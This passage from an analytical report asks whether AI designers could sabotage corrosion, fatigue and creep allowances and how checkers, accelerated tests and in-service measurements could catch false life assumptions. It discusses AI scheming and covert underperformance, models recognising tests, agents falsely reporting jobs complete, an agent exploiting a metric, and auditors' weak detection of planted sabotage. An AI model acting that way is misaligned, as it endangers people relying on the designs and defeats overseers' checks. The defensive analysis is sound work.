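Researchers have also sabotaged a design to see whether the attack would work. In *dr0wned* (2016), Belikovetsky, Yampolskiy and colleagues altered the design file for a drone's propeller so that it would look normal, fit the drone and fail only after some use. They printed the propeller on a desktop 3D printer and flew the drone until the propeller broke.

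The researchers began with bench tests, taping the drone to a table in a closed room and rapidly increasing the motor speed. A propeller made from the original file ran at more than 15,000 revolutions per minute for over five minutes. One made from an altered file broke after about ten seconds, at 10,457 revolutions per minute.

For the flight test, the researchers first fitted the drone with four propellers printed from the original file, and it flew normally for more than five minutes. They then replaced one propeller with an altered one and sent the drone through a series of rapid climbs. It completed three, but on the fourth, 1 minute and 43 seconds into the flight, the altered propeller broke apart. The drone fell from a considerable height, which destroyed its camera and one of its motors.

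The experiment showed that a change to a design file can destroy a machine that seems to work at first. But the failure came after only 103 seconds, and the example pressure vessel has a design life of twenty years, about six million times as long. The drone's owner could probably have caught the bad propeller by running the motors at full power on the ground for a few minutes.

It is also hard to tell how much fatigue contributed to the failure. The propeller survived three climbs before breaking on the fourth, which suggests that damage was accumulating. But it broke at the peak of the drone's upward acceleration, when the load was high, and the altered propeller on the bench failed within seconds, so the one in flight may have been too weak for that load. One flight with one altered propeller cannot distinguish between these explanations. The researchers also did not report running the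 normal propellers until they broke, so the test showed only that the altered one lasted less than about a third as long.

Belikovetsky and colleagues argue that similar attacks are possible on industrial systems that print metal parts for safety-critical machines, but they did not test such a system. An experiment that addressed degradation allowances more directly would load many normal and altered parts at realistic levels until they failed, then compare how long the two groups lasted. It would also need to check whether the altered parts passed the usual acceptance tests.

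In the drone experiment, the owner could have found the tampering by comparing the file on the computer with the copy the propeller's designer had supplied. Bradken's laboratory had genuine test results that someone could compare with the falsified ones, and fast16's victims could have compared their results with those from a clean computer. If an AI designer assumes too low a corrosion rate from the start, there may be no correct version of the design to compare it with, so a checker would have to work out the right rate from other evidence.

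## Could today's AI systems do this, and is there evidence that they would?

People carried out all of the tampering in those cases. To sabotage a degradation allowance, an AI designer would need the ability to do the design work, access to designs that somebody will build, and an inclination to make them fail. Each of these needs its own evidence, because a model could have some of them without the others.

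### How well AI agents do engineering work

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps with software tools. *PLE* (Han, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on 14 models, using 85 jobs of the kind that engineering firms bill for. A typical job came with about 60 files, including drawings, spreadsheets and outdated revisions, and the agent had to hand in finished work such as a calculation workbook or a 3D model. The best performer, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 50.6% overall, with 69.9% on civil, 46.6% on structural and 40.5% on mechanical engineering.

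About half of the jobs had strict requirements for safety and feasibility. On these jobs, each part of Opus 5.5's submissions met 91% of its requirements on average, but only 41.3% of the parts met all the strict ones. A mostly correct design with one unsafe figure is therefore normal at present, so a deliberate flaw of that kind would not stand out.

Agents do somewhat worse when they have to operate professional engineering software. Gao, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 306 tasks in *EngiWorld*, and the best, Claude Opus 5, scored 44.7 out of 100. In computer-aided engineering, the category that covers simulation, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 33.5 and Opus 5 scored somewhat higher. When a task passed a design through several programs, only six of 168 attempts succeeded. In one failure, the drawing lost its scale when it moved to the next program, an error much like the unconverted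 velocities at San Onofre.

These scores go out of date quickly. Both companies have since released stronger models. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026), which tests how well models build mechanical simulations from text, reports that larger and newer models perform better.

A more impressive result comes from finite-element analysis, which divides a part into thousands of small pieces and calculates the stress and strain in each. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra redesign a magnesium stent, a mesh tube that a balloon expands inside an artery. The agent could change about 1,650 values in the design and run 15 simulations of about two hours each. It lowered the strain in the stent's bends by 32%, for $19 of model use. Tosca, an industrial program for optimising shapes,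 lowered it by 10% with the same number of simulations. The researchers also tested one of the agent's earlier designs in a more detailed simulation that the agent had never seen, and the strain was still 14% lower than in the original stent.

People wrote the set-up for those simulations (the loads, material data and limits), and the researchers deliberately gave the agent no control over it. When they let six models write their own set-up for a simple bar, the weakest accepted set-ups that measured the wrong thing and reported success. Assumptions about service life also enter a calculation through its set-up, so an agent that doesn't control the set-up has little opportunity to falsify them. That separation may not last, as *MechFoundry* (2026) describes agents built on Claude Opus 5.5 that both set up and run the analysis, for 50 objects ranging from furniture to vehicle parts.

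Some systems for checking designs against building codes also use AI both to produce the design and to check it. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026) describes an earlier system for reinforced concrete in which separate agents extract the inputs, analyse the structure and design the steel bars, then check each other's work. This should catch slips, but if all the agents run on one model, they may share its mistakes, and the check would not be independent.

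Sabotaging an allowance probably takes less skill than these tests require, because a model that can enter a corrosion rate in a calculation can also enter a lower one. Knowing the right rate is harder, and the tests provide much less evidence about whether models can do that.

### Tests of fatigue, corrosion and creep

A short search found no test that scores AI-produced designs on fatigue life, corrosion allowances or creep life. Han and colleagues include a review of a tank's wall thickness, but give no separate score for degradation. The agents in *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (2026) receive feedback on stress, displacement, vibration frequencies and buckling, all of which describe the part as built. The fatigue benchmark *SIFBench* (2025) tests only the prediction of stress intensity at a crack, which is one input to a fatigue-life calculation.

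The nearest substitute is the test of alloy knowledge in *Benchmarking language models and agents for scientific reasoning in evolving materials laboratories* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026). Eleven models were given 200 tasks, mainly on aluminium alloys and on high-entropy alloys, which mix several metals in similar amounts. The models scored 92% to 99% on calculations for which the question supplied every input, but 23% to 31% when they had to predict how a particular material would respond. For 75 quantities that all the models estimated, a model's typical error was a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. GPT-6 Astra was wrong by a factor of ten or more on 26 of its predictions.

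In one of the tasks, which concerned fatigue, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first estimated that an alloy would last 150,000 cycles at 450 megapascals. After reading related studies, it changed this to 100,000, close to the measured 106,000. At 200 megapascals it estimated 3 million cycles both times, but the measured life was 740,000. An engineer who used that estimate with a scatter factor of 3 would retire the part after a million cycles, by which time a typical specimen would have broken.

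This is a single example, and Dong and colleagues took it from a set of problems that models had already failed. Still, the error was in the longer life, which matters more for a part meant to last decades. *A Certifiable Machine Learning-Based Pipeline to Predict Fatigue Life of Aircraft Structures* (2025) reports a similar weakness in a specialised program. The program was less accurate for parts with longer lives because, when the damage is small, even a small error in it greatly changes the predicted life.

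SCARA is a demonstration agent that assesses the corrosion risk to steel. *From Knowledge to Action* (2026), a collection of projects from a 2025 hackathon, reports that it did about 15% better than a general-purpose model but was less accurate than algorithms trained for the task. *LAST-RAG* (2026) describes a language model that helps to choose the statistical model for corrosion, crack or battery data. Neither system had to set an allowance. The search found nothing comparable for creep.

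Poor estimates limit what a saboteur could plan, because a model that doesn't know the true corrosion rate can't predict when a wall will fail. They also make sabotage harder to identify. If honest estimates are often wrong by a factor of two, a checker who finds one corrosion rate at half its proper value has little evidence of whether it was sabotage or a mistake.

### Who builds from AI output, and who reviews it

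Han and colleagues point out that licensed professionals still sign off the designs of buildings and infrastructure, because errors are costly and can be catastrophic. *Risks of AI-driven product development and strategies for their mitigation* (Göpfert, Weinand and colleagues, 2025) describes the automation of product development as still at an early stage. Its count of yearly publications on AI and engineering rose sevenfold between about 2017 and 2024, but that measures research interest, not use. None of these works measured how many AI-designed parts have been built, so it is hard to say how much access AI designers have today.

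A signature also doesn't guarantee that anyone examined the assumptions about service life, since reviewers mostly repeat the strength calculation. Göpfert and colleagues expect review to get weaker as AI systems improve. People tend to accept a machine's output (automation bias), and they check less carefully when they rarely find errors.

Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of an AI system's designs contain a serious error and that reviewers catch 90% of them. One design in 100 then goes out with an error. If the error rate falls to 2% and the reviewers relax until they catch only 40%, the figure is 1.2 in 100. But a deliberate flaw that is as easy to spot as an honest error now has a 60% chance of getting through, up from 10%. A better AI designer can therefore leave the number of honest errors that get past review about the same while making sabotage much easier.

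Göpfert and colleagues also argue that companies may become less sensitive to unethical behaviour if they replace human engineers, who can object to it or expose it. The Bradken case supports this argument, since a laboratory employee exposed the fraud and an automated laboratory might have had nobody who could.

AI may also take on part of the inspection work. *ConMem* (2026) reports growing interest in agents that retrieve and interpret old inspection records for steel equipment. If the same model were used to propose a vessel's corrosion rate and later to interpret the vessel's thickness readings, a single error about corrosion could affect both the design and the in-service inspections, as a common-cause error.

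### What is known about inclination

None of the engineering tests were designed to detect sabotage, although some recorded false reports. In Gao and colleagues' test, 87% of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures and 74% of Claude Opus 5's ended with the agent declaring the job complete. One final report stated that all requirements were met, although a mounting hole did not match the source design. Gao and colleagues attribute such failures to agents checking their own work poorly. That seems likelier than deception, but the test did not examine whether a model had noticed the fault before it reported success, which would make the report deceptive.

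The most direct negative finding is that current models do not appear to sabotage AI safety research on their own. Some models have covertly underperformed on tasks, however, and this is more relevant here because a model that deliberately sets an allowance too low is also doing worse work than it could.

Clean test results have become harder to interpret. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. A harmful inclination could also go undetected if a model behaved well only when it recognised a test. Clean results therefore deserve less weight, though this is not evidence that a model is hiding something. Engineering tests would also have to assess more than the strength of a model's designs when new.

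Google DeepMind has argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, even if it were inclined to scheme. Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. The company made this argument in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation, and it used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these. Even if the argument holds for this 2025 model, it does not cover the model's successors.

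*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by six outside reviewers, disputes the first step with two counterexamples. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In 2024, a bad update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In both cases, somebody had access to an important system and the ordinary controls failed, so no stealth was needed.

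A wrong life assumption could do harm in the same way. An engineer could approve one wrong number, and every vessel built to that design would have too thin a wall. But both of the reviewers' examples were accidents, and their effects appeared immediately. They show that ordinary controls can miss a serious error, but they aren't evidence of whether an AI system would exploit that.

The reviewers also had to define severe harm, because DeepMind's safety case had not. They chose losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. One faulty pressure vessel would rarely cause that much harm, but a false assumption repeated across a fleet could. The contamination of Pratt & Whitney's discs was unintentional, and its estimated cost was several times the $1 billion threshold.

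They also asked for each safety case to state how long it remains valid. This matters a lot for slow damage, because a safety case may last only until the next model replaces the one it covers, while the vessels the earlier model designed stay in service for decades.

### Does a delayed flaw need a distant goal?

There is a fairly strong argument that an AI system would not choose this kind of sabotage. A flaw counts as sabotage only if the system chose it because it could cause a failure, and here the failure would come years later. Developers mostly train models on tasks that last minutes or hours. It isn't obvious why this would give a model a goal that a crack in year 20 could serve, especially when the model will probably be out of use by then.

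A simple formula shows what the argument depends on. Let V be the value to the system of a failure today, C the cost of being caught, p the chance that a reviewer catches the flaw, and d the fraction of the value that remains after each year of delay. If the failure comes t years later, sabotage is worthwhile only if

(1 − p) × V × d^t > p × C

If p is 10% and the value halves each year (d = 0.5), V has to be more than about a ninth of C for an immediate failure and more than about 114 times C for a failure in ten years. If d is 1, delay doesn't reduce the value, and a delayed flaw becomes the better choice because reviewers are less likely to notice it. Nobody has shown that a model's choices follow such a formula, but the disagreement is largely about d.

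One reply is that the distant goal can belong to a person rather than the AI. Someone as patient as the makers of Stuxnet's early version could direct an AI system that produces designs. Göpfert and colleagues list several ways in which outsiders can manipulate such a system, including poisoned training data and prompt injection (instructions planted in material that the model reads). Their example is a bias towards a particular supplier. For defending against this threat, knowing whether a model refuses harmful instructions and where its project files came from is much more useful than evidence that it never sabotages anything unprompted.

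Training could also leave a model with a habit of choosing low corrosion rates. The formula would not apply in that case, because the model would not be weighing future gains. If someone had planted the habit so that parts would fail, the flaw would be deliberate even though the model had no plan of its own.

Training might also give a model a long-range goal that nobody intended. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case consider a related scenario in which one model weakens a company's safety systems and a later model exploits the weakness. The first model would not need to be in use when the harm occurs, but it would still need some reason to favour what comes after it. The reviewers brainstormed their scenarios, so these are possibilities to guard against, not reports of anything a model has done.

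### Trimming without intent

The best-supported reply is that an optimiser can trim an allowance without any goal of causing failure, as in the vessel example near the start. Göpfert and colleagues warn that an AI system may overlook requirements that people find too obvious to write down. Withstanding 20 years of corrosion could easily be one of these.

The stent experiment gives a good example, although Tosca caused the problem, not the AI agent. The researchers set Tosca to reduce the peak stress on the surfaces it could move, and that stress kept falling until it was 39% below its starting value. Meanwhile, strain built up in patches next to the links and supports, which Tosca could not move and its target did not cover. At the worst point, the strain reached about 2.7 times the highest strain covered by the material data.

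GPT-6 Astra did not do this, but it used nearly all the room the limits allowed. Its best design ended 0.003 mm inside the limit on the stent's inner width and within 0.3% of the limit on metal. The limits also covered shortening and length, but none covered corrosion or repeated loading after the stent was in place, so the strain score can't show how long the new design would last.

In pilot runs, the model had also proposed lengthening the stent for two versions of the prompt, which reduced the percentage shortening without any real improvement, so the researchers stated the limit in absolute terms.

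Scores that reward cheap designs can have the same effect on an allowance. For many of their design jobs, Han and colleagues use the formula

s = 0.4p + 0.6 × G × Q

where s is the score and p is the fraction of requirements met. G is 1 if the design meets every strict requirement and 0 otherwise. Q measures the quality of the design, and for jobs that ask for the cheapest acceptable design it runs from 0 for an ordinary one to 1 for the cheapest possible.

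Suppose the task is to design the vessel that needs 10 mm of steel to hold its pressure, cost is proportional to wall thickness, and an ordinary design has a 13 mm wall. If no requirement mentions corrosion, a 10 mm wall scores 100%, while a 12 mm wall, which includes a 2 mm corrosion allowance, scores 57%. Training a model on such scores would teach it to leave the allowance out.

A strict requirement that at least 10 mm of wall remain in year 20 reverses the ranking. With an expected loss of 0.1 mm a year, the 12 mm wall becomes the cheapest acceptable design and scores 100%, while the 10 mm wall scores less than 40%. The requirement works only if someone other than the AI designer supplies the corrosion rate, because an AI that chose its own rate could justify a thinner wall by assuming less corrosion.

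## Can checkers find a false life assumption before anything is built?

Checkers can find many false life assumptions before construction, but they have to work out the correct values themselves. A reviewer who accepts the designer's corrosion rate and repeats the arithmetic will approve the 13 mm example vessel whether it would last 30 years or ten. The cheapest checks need only documents, while the most convincing ones involve testing real metal for weeks or months.

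### Tracing and recalculating

Checkers can start by tracing each number to its source. If the design assumes a corrosion rate of 0.1 mm a year, for example, the checker opens the table, test report or plant record that the designer cited and compares its conditions with the buyer's description of the fluid. This exposes a rate that has no source or that applies to a cooler or cleaner fluid. The check is quick because a simple vessel has only a handful of life assumptions.

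The source given for a rate is sometimes another design. Cenosco, which sells inspection software, advises in its handbook that engineers with few reliable measurements should use a predicted rate, from modelling or from a cautious assessment based on experience or the design. That is sensible when nothing better exists. But if the next designer then cites "the rate used at our other plant", the figure may never have come from a measurement. A checker should trace each rate back to a measurement, and record any that can't be traced to one.

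Tracing a value to its source cannot show that the source is false. A Navy engineer who traced a casting's toughness back to Bradken's laboratory would have found a test card that falsely showed a passing result. Accurate records can also mislead, as Chevron's thickness readings did because they came from the wrong pieces of pipe.

Recalculation tests the steps between the inputs and the answer. A second engineer using different software should catch an arithmetic slip or a faulty program like the one used for San Onofre. If the threat is malware such as fast16, the second engineer also needs a computer that the malware could not have reached. Recalculation will not expose a false rate if both engineers start from it, so the second should choose a rate from the buyer's specification before seeing the designer's. People's estimates tend to drift towards a number they have already read.

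### Comparing values and varying them

A checker can also compare the design with code minimums and with similar plant. This works well for values that should be nearly the same everywhere, such as the allowable stress in a common steel, but much less well for corrosion rates, because honest estimates of them differ widely.

If honest estimates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and two thirds of them fall within a factor of two of the true rate, about one in six will be half the true rate or less. A single low value is therefore mainly a reason to ask for more evidence.

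Comparing an AI designer's corrosion rates with independent specialists' estimates works better when the checker has many designs from the same designer. If the designer's rates for 20 vessels average half of what the specialists expect, and the errors in the 20 estimates are unrelated, an average that low would occur by chance only a few times in a million. The checker could then correct all 20 designs before anyone builds them. The comparison would not show why the rates were low, and it would miss a single low rate among 19 normal ones.

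Similar plant is a useful reference only if its figures have a different origin, unlike those in Mitsubishi's comparison for San Onofre.

The checker can next vary the inputs to see which ones most affect the result. It is more useful to change each input by a plausible error than to change them all by the same percentage, which would be misleading because engineers know some inputs much better than others. The example vessel needs 10 mm of wall thickness to withstand pressure, has a 3 mm corrosion allowance and should last 30 years.

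| Change to one input | Years until the wall reaches its required thickness |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| Plate 0.3 mm thinner than ordered | 27 |
| Working pressure 5% higher | 25 |
| Corrosion rate twice as high | 15 |
| Corrosion rate three times as high | 10 |

The corrosion rate deserves most of the checker's time. The checker can also work backwards from the required life to the highest acceptable rate. For the vessel to last at least 15 years, the true rate must be no more than 0.2 mm a year, and a corrosion specialist may find it easier to say whether the rate could exceed that than to name the exact figure.

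Varying the inputs shows which errors would matter, but not whether a value is wrong. It also covers only the inputs in the formula. The thickness calculation has no term for silicon, so varying its inputs would not have revealed the problem at Richmond.

### Accelerated life tests

A short test can catch a large error in an assumed corrosion rate. If the real rate were 0.3 mm a year instead of the assumed 0.1, the steel coupon described earlier would lose three grams in 90 days instead of one, a difference that a laboratory balance can easily measure. But the checker needs a realistic sample of the fluid, and for a new process the fluid may not exist yet.

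Other kinds of damage appear too slowly to test under normal conditions. Escobar and Meeker (2006), in *A Review of Accelerated Test Models*, give the example of a communications satellite whose makers may have only eight months to test parts that must work for 10 or 15 years. Engineers therefore speed up the damage in an accelerated life test and use the result to estimate how long the part would last in normal use.

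The simplest way to shorten a life test is to use the product more often. Escobar and Meeker describe a washing-machine bearing that typically lasts 12 years at eight loads a week. At 112 loads a week, it should last about ten months. Fatigue tests can be sped up the same way. A machine applying 50 load cycles a second reaches ten million cycles in about two days. But this assumes that each cycle does the same damage at any speed. Fast cycling can heat the metal. In a corrosive fluid, it also leaves less time for corrosion during each cycle, so a part may survive more cycles in the test than in service.

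Heat is another common way to speed up damage. The usual conversion uses the Arrhenius relationship, named after the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius, which describes how temperature changes the rate of a simple chemical reaction:

AF = exp[11,605 × E × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

AF is the acceleration factor, the number of hours of normal use that one hour of testing represents. T₁ is the temperature in use and T₂ the temperature in the test, both in kelvin. E is the activation energy in electronvolts, which is roughly the energy barrier that the reaction has to overcome. A higher barrier makes the reaction more sensitive to heat. The predicted life is then

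life in use = life in test × AF

Escobar and Meeker apply this to an electrical part joined with adhesive, which would run at 50 °C and which engineers planned to test at 120 °C. Experience with the product suggested an activation energy between 0.4 and 0.6 electronvolts. If a part lasts 1,000 hours in the test, its predicted life in use depends heavily on which value the engineer picks:

| Activation energy (electronvolts) | Acceleration factor | Predicted life in use |
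|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 12.9 | 1.5 years |
| 0.5 | 24.5 | 2.8 years |
| 0.6 | 46.4 | 5.3 years |

Even if the laboratory did everything right, the prediction could still be wrong by a factor of more than three. ReliaWiki's *Arrhenius Relationship*, a reference page for reliability engineers, points out that when an engineer assumes the activation energy, that assumption alone determines the acceleration factor.

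Testing more parts does not correct a false life assumption. Analog Devices' *Details of Reliability Calculations* converts 1,000 hours at 125 °C into about ten years at 55 °C, using an assumed activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts and an acceleration factor of 77. It then calculates confidence intervals for the failure rate from the number of chips tested. Those intervals account for sampling error but not for error in the acceleration factor. If the right activation energy for some kind of failure were 0.5 electronvolts, the factor would be about 22 and the true failure rate would be about 3.5 times the calculated one, however many chips were tested.

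A better test measures the activation energy. Escobar and Meeker describe a trial of an electronic device meant to run at 10 °C. None of the 30 units kept at 10 °C failed, so that group alone revealed little about how long the device would last. But 10 of 100 units failed at 40 °C, 9 of 20 at 60 °C and 14 of 15 at 80 °C, and the trend across temperatures gives an estimate of the activation energy. When a designer cites an accelerated test, a checker should ask whether the acceleration factor came from such a trend or from a handbook.

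A measured acceleration factor can still be wrong if a different process dominates at the lower temperature. In a made-up case, two reactions attack the same adhesive. One has an activation energy of 0.8 electronvolts and does 90% of the damage at 120 °C, and the other has an activation energy of 0.4 electronvolts and does the remaining 10%. At 50 °C the first is 167 times slower and the second only 13 times slower, so the second does most of the damage. The true acceleration factor is about 76, so an engineer who used 167 would predict more than twice the actual life. The early creep ratings for Grade 91 steel were wrong for a similar reason.

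Manufacturers run some accelerated tests to find weak points in a product's design, not to predict its life. They shake, heat and cool the product far beyond normal conditions. Escobar and Meeker warn that using the results to predict performance in normal service is at best very risky. If a designer cites a pass in such a test to support a 20-year life, the checker should not count it as evidence.

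### The Comet's test cabin

A fatigue test on full-size hardware can also mislead if the hardware differs from the product. The de Havilland Comet became the first jet airliner to carry passengers in May 1952. Two Comets broke up over the Mediterranean in 1954, near Elba in January and near Naples in April, killing all 56 people on board.

*Civil Aircraft Accident* (Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation, 1955), the report of the court of inquiry into the Comet crashes, describes unusually thorough testing. British rules required a cabin strong enough for twice its working pressure. De Havilland designed for two and a half times, then pressurised a 26-foot (8 m) section of the front cabin to twice the working pressure. The company and the board responsible for British airworthiness both believed that a cabin undamaged by this test would not later fail from fatigue. De Havilland expected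 the cabin to last about 10,000 pressurised flights.

In 1953, when regulators were drafting the first fatigue requirements for pressure cabins, de Havilland pressurised the same test section about 16,000 more times. The skin failed at the corner of a window after a total of about 18,000 pressurisations. No Comet had yet made more than about 800 pressurised flights, so the margin looked ample.

After the accidents, government researchers put a complete Comet in a water tank and simulated flights by pumping water in and out of the cabin. It also failed at the corner of a window, but much sooner.

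| Cabin | Pressurisations before failure |
|---|---|
| De Havilland's test section | about 18,000 |
| Complete aircraft in the tank | 3,060, of which 1,230 were real flights |
| Aircraft lost near Elba | 1,290 |
| Aircraft lost near Naples | 900 |

Searchers recovered very little of the Naples aircraft, so the court attributed its loss to fatigue mainly because the circumstances matched those at Elba.

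The test section outlasted the other cabins at least partly because of its earlier strength test. At twice the working pressure, the metal at the window corners stretched permanently, while most of the skin around it stayed elastic. When the pressure was released, the surrounding skin compressed the stretched metal, which reduced the stress there at normal cabin pressure. This invisible change made the corners last longer. The Comets in service had not undergone this overload.

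The court called the overload "at any rate a partial explanation" of the test section's long life. The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* attributes that long life largely to the overload. The test section also differed from a real cabin in other ways. It had fewer windows, and a stiff bulkhead closed its open end near the windows that mattered.

Natural variation probably can't explain the gap by itself. The court's experts expected fatigue lives to vary by a factor of at least nine between nominally identical structures under such high stress. If the test section had been the strongest in a ninefold range, the weakest cabin would still have lasted about 2,000 flights, and both lost aircraft had made far fewer. Variation was still a good reason to doubt the planned 10,000 flights, since 18,000 cycles on one specimen gives a scatter factor of only 1.8.

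The strength test also made the true stress harder to believe. De Havilland had calculated an average stress of about 190 megapascals over two or three inches of skin near the window corners. The government researchers used strain gauges, which measure how far metal stretches, and estimated about 300 megapascals at the very edge. De Havilland objected that this would mean nearly 600 megapascals at twice the working pressure, about 30% more than the metal could bear, yet the test section had not broken. The metal had stretched instead, which explained both why the section passed its strength test and, at least in part, why it then lasted so long.

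One of de Havilland's engineers told the court he had known that an overload might prolong the section's life, but thought this didn't matter because the result amply covered the aircraft's immediate future. The court considered his conclusion reasonable given what engineers knew then, and did not blame the company.

Two months before the Elba accident, engineers repaired a door on that aircraft and tested the cabin at a third above its working pressure. The cabin passed, but the test, like the example vessel's water test, gave little indication of how much life remained.

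According to the FAA, British rules began in 1956 to require a fatigue test on a complete cabin that had not already been through strength tests. A checker who receives an impressive test result should hold it to the same standard by getting the specimen's full history and a list of its differences from the product.

### Can auditors spot a planted flaw?

All of these checks are meant to find a wrong number, whatever the reason for it. Two experiments in 2026 tested whether auditors could tell sabotaged projects from honest ones, though the projects were machine-learning research, not engineering. Auditors scored each project for how likely it was to be sabotaged. The usual summary of such scores is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen sabotaged project scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and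 perfect judgement gives 1.

In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, human auditors with AI assistance scored 0.59, which was not significantly better than guessing. In the other experiment, the best AI auditor scored 0.77.

Scores like these become much less useful when sabotage is rare. At one cut-off in the first experiment, the human auditors flagged 51% of the sabotaged work and 31% of the honest work. If checkers of engineering designs did equally well, the results for 1,000 designs would depend on how many were sabotaged:

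| Sabotaged designs | Sabotaged and flagged | Honest and flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 255 | 155 | 62% |
| 100 | 51 | 279 | 15% |
| 10 | 5 | 307 | 1.6% |

The auditors knew that each project had an even chance of being sabotaged, as in the top row. In the bottom row, the checkers would have to investigate 312 designs to find five sabotaged ones, and they would clear five other sabotaged designs. Adding a second group of equally good and fully independent checkers would not help much. Both groups would flag the same design in only a quarter of the sabotage cases, and about 2.7% of all the designs they both flagged would be sabotaged.

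False alarms are the main problem here. If one design in 100 is sabotaged and checkers catch 51% of the sabotage, at least half of their flags will be correct only if they wrongly flag no more than about 0.5% of the honest designs.

### Would engineering checkers do better?

Engineering checkers have some advantages over the research auditors. They can compare a stress with the allowable value in a code, and a laboratory can measure a corrosion rate. The auditors could also run experiments, but they had only 90 minutes of working time for each project and no published standard for the right answer.

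A physical test can raise far fewer false alarms than a reader acting on suspicion. Suppose a coupon test detects 95% of rates that are dangerously low and wrongly rejects 2% of sound ones. These figures are made up, but plausible if the error is as large as a factor of three. If one rate in 100 is bad, about a third of the test's alarms would be correct, compared with 1.6% of the auditors' flags. The test would add little to the cost of a vessel meant to hold pressure for decades.

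Engineers also don't have to prove sabotage before they act. They can thicken a wall that is too thin whether the cause was malice, a mistake or an optimiser saving weight. If checkers look for every kind of error, more of the designs count as bad, and a larger share of the flags are worth following up. If 30% of an AI designer's life assumptions were wrong for any reason, and checkers again flagged 51% of the bad ones and 31% of the good ones, about 41% of their flags would be correct. Most of the correct flags would be for honest errors, so the checkers would get safer designs but learn little more about the designer's intentions.

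The advantages shrink when an assumption is a matter of judgement. Nobody can look up how often a plant's operators will shut it down over 30 years, how hot one corner of a boiler will run or whether the owner will switch to a more corrosive feed. Two competent engineers can disagree about such forecasts by more than the design's margin, and a test designed around a forecast will share its error. The research auditors faced many such choices, so their poor results are probably a better guide to forecasts of loading and environment than to material properties. Neither experiment included an engineering design, so the detection rate for a low degradation allowance is unknown.

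### Fixing the allowance by rule

A buyer or a code could also take the decision away from the designer by requiring every carbon steel vessel to have at least 3 mm of corrosion allowance, which is already common practice. A checker can verify that by reading a drawing. Such rules can also have legal force. For example, US federal regulations incorporate the *Pressure Vessel Inspection Code*, so operators covered by those regulations must follow the code's inspection intervals.

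The drawback is wasted steel. If the example vessel is 6 m long, each extra millimetre of wall adds about 300 kg. In a mild fluid that removes only 1 mm in 30 years, a 3 mm rule would add roughly 600 kg of unneeded steel, which would cost about $3,000 at an assumed $5 per kilogram of finished steelwork. A plant owner might accept this cost more easily for one vessel with toxic contents than for a thousand water tanks.

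Fatigue allowances are a greater burden in things that move. With a stress-life exponent of 5, doubling a part's design life means lowering the stress by about 13%, which takes about 15% more metal in a part under simple tension. An airliner has to carry that metal on every flight. The Comet's designers needed a structure as light as possible to give the aircraft a useful payload and range, so a large fixed allowance might have made it unprofitable.

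Aircraft makers also came to depend less on the predicted life by building fail-safe structures, in which neighbouring parts can carry the load if one part breaks, and design features stop or turn a crack. Boeing used this approach for the 707, while the Comet's safety depended on replacing or repairing critical parts before the end of a calculated life. The FAA notes that fail-safe designs can be heavier or more complex. However, a false fatigue life is less likely to destroy a fail-safe aircraft, provided that inspectors find the broken part before its neighbours crack too.

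Rules can also be combined with judgement by letting an AI designer exceed the minimum corrosion allowance freely, but go below it only if someone else has measured the corrosion rate. Buyers would then pay for tests mainly where the savings justified them. The designer should not choose which rule applies either. If the code allowed 1 mm for mild fluids and required 6 mm for severe ones, calling a severe fluid mild would have the same effect as understating the corrosion rate, so the buyer or an independent specialist should classify the fluid.

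A minimum corrosion allowance also protects a vessel only up to the corrosion rate it was set for. If the true rate is higher, the owner will need measurements taken in service to notice.

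## How soon can measurements in service reveal it?

How long it takes depends mainly on the kind of damage. Corrosion and wear remove metal from the day a component enters service, so even an early measurement gives some information about the true rate. A part that will eventually fail from fatigue may show no sign of damage for most of its life. The FAA's guidance on ageing airliners, *Establishing and Implementing Limit of Validity to Prevent Widespread Fatigue Damage* (2011), describes a long period before the first small cracks start to grow, during which the structure keeps nearly all its original strength. Creep falls in between, because hot metal stretches from the start, but often by too little to measure reliably, and the tiny holes that lead to a break usually appear late.

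### Thickness readings

The designer of the vessel with the 13 mm wall assumed a loss of 0.1 mm a year when the true rate was 0.3 mm, so the gap between the predicted and actual wall thickness grows by 0.2 mm a year. Suppose the error in each thickness reading has a standard deviation of 0.25 mm, so about two thirds of readings fall within 0.25 mm of the true thickness. The owner calculates the loss by subtracting a later reading from one taken when the vessel was new. The error in the result combines the errors in both readings, and its standard deviation is 0.25 × √2, or about 0.35 mm.

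The owner might investigate if the measured loss exceeds the prediction by more than two standard deviations, or 0.71 mm. If the assumed rate were right, this would happen by chance about once in 44 checks. At the true rate, the gap reaches 0.71 mm after about 3.5 years. Averaging measurements from ten points with independent errors divides the standard deviation by √10, so the gap exceeds two standard deviations after about 1.1 years.

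At those times a check has only a 50% chance of raising the alarm, because the reading error is as likely to reduce the measured gap as to increase it. Reaching a 95% chance takes nearly twice as long.

| Measurements | Even chance of an alarm | 95% chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One point, measured when new and once later | 3.5 years | 6.4 years |
| One point, measured every month | 1.8 years | 2.7 years |
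| Average of ten points, measured when new and once later | 1.1 years | 2.0 years |

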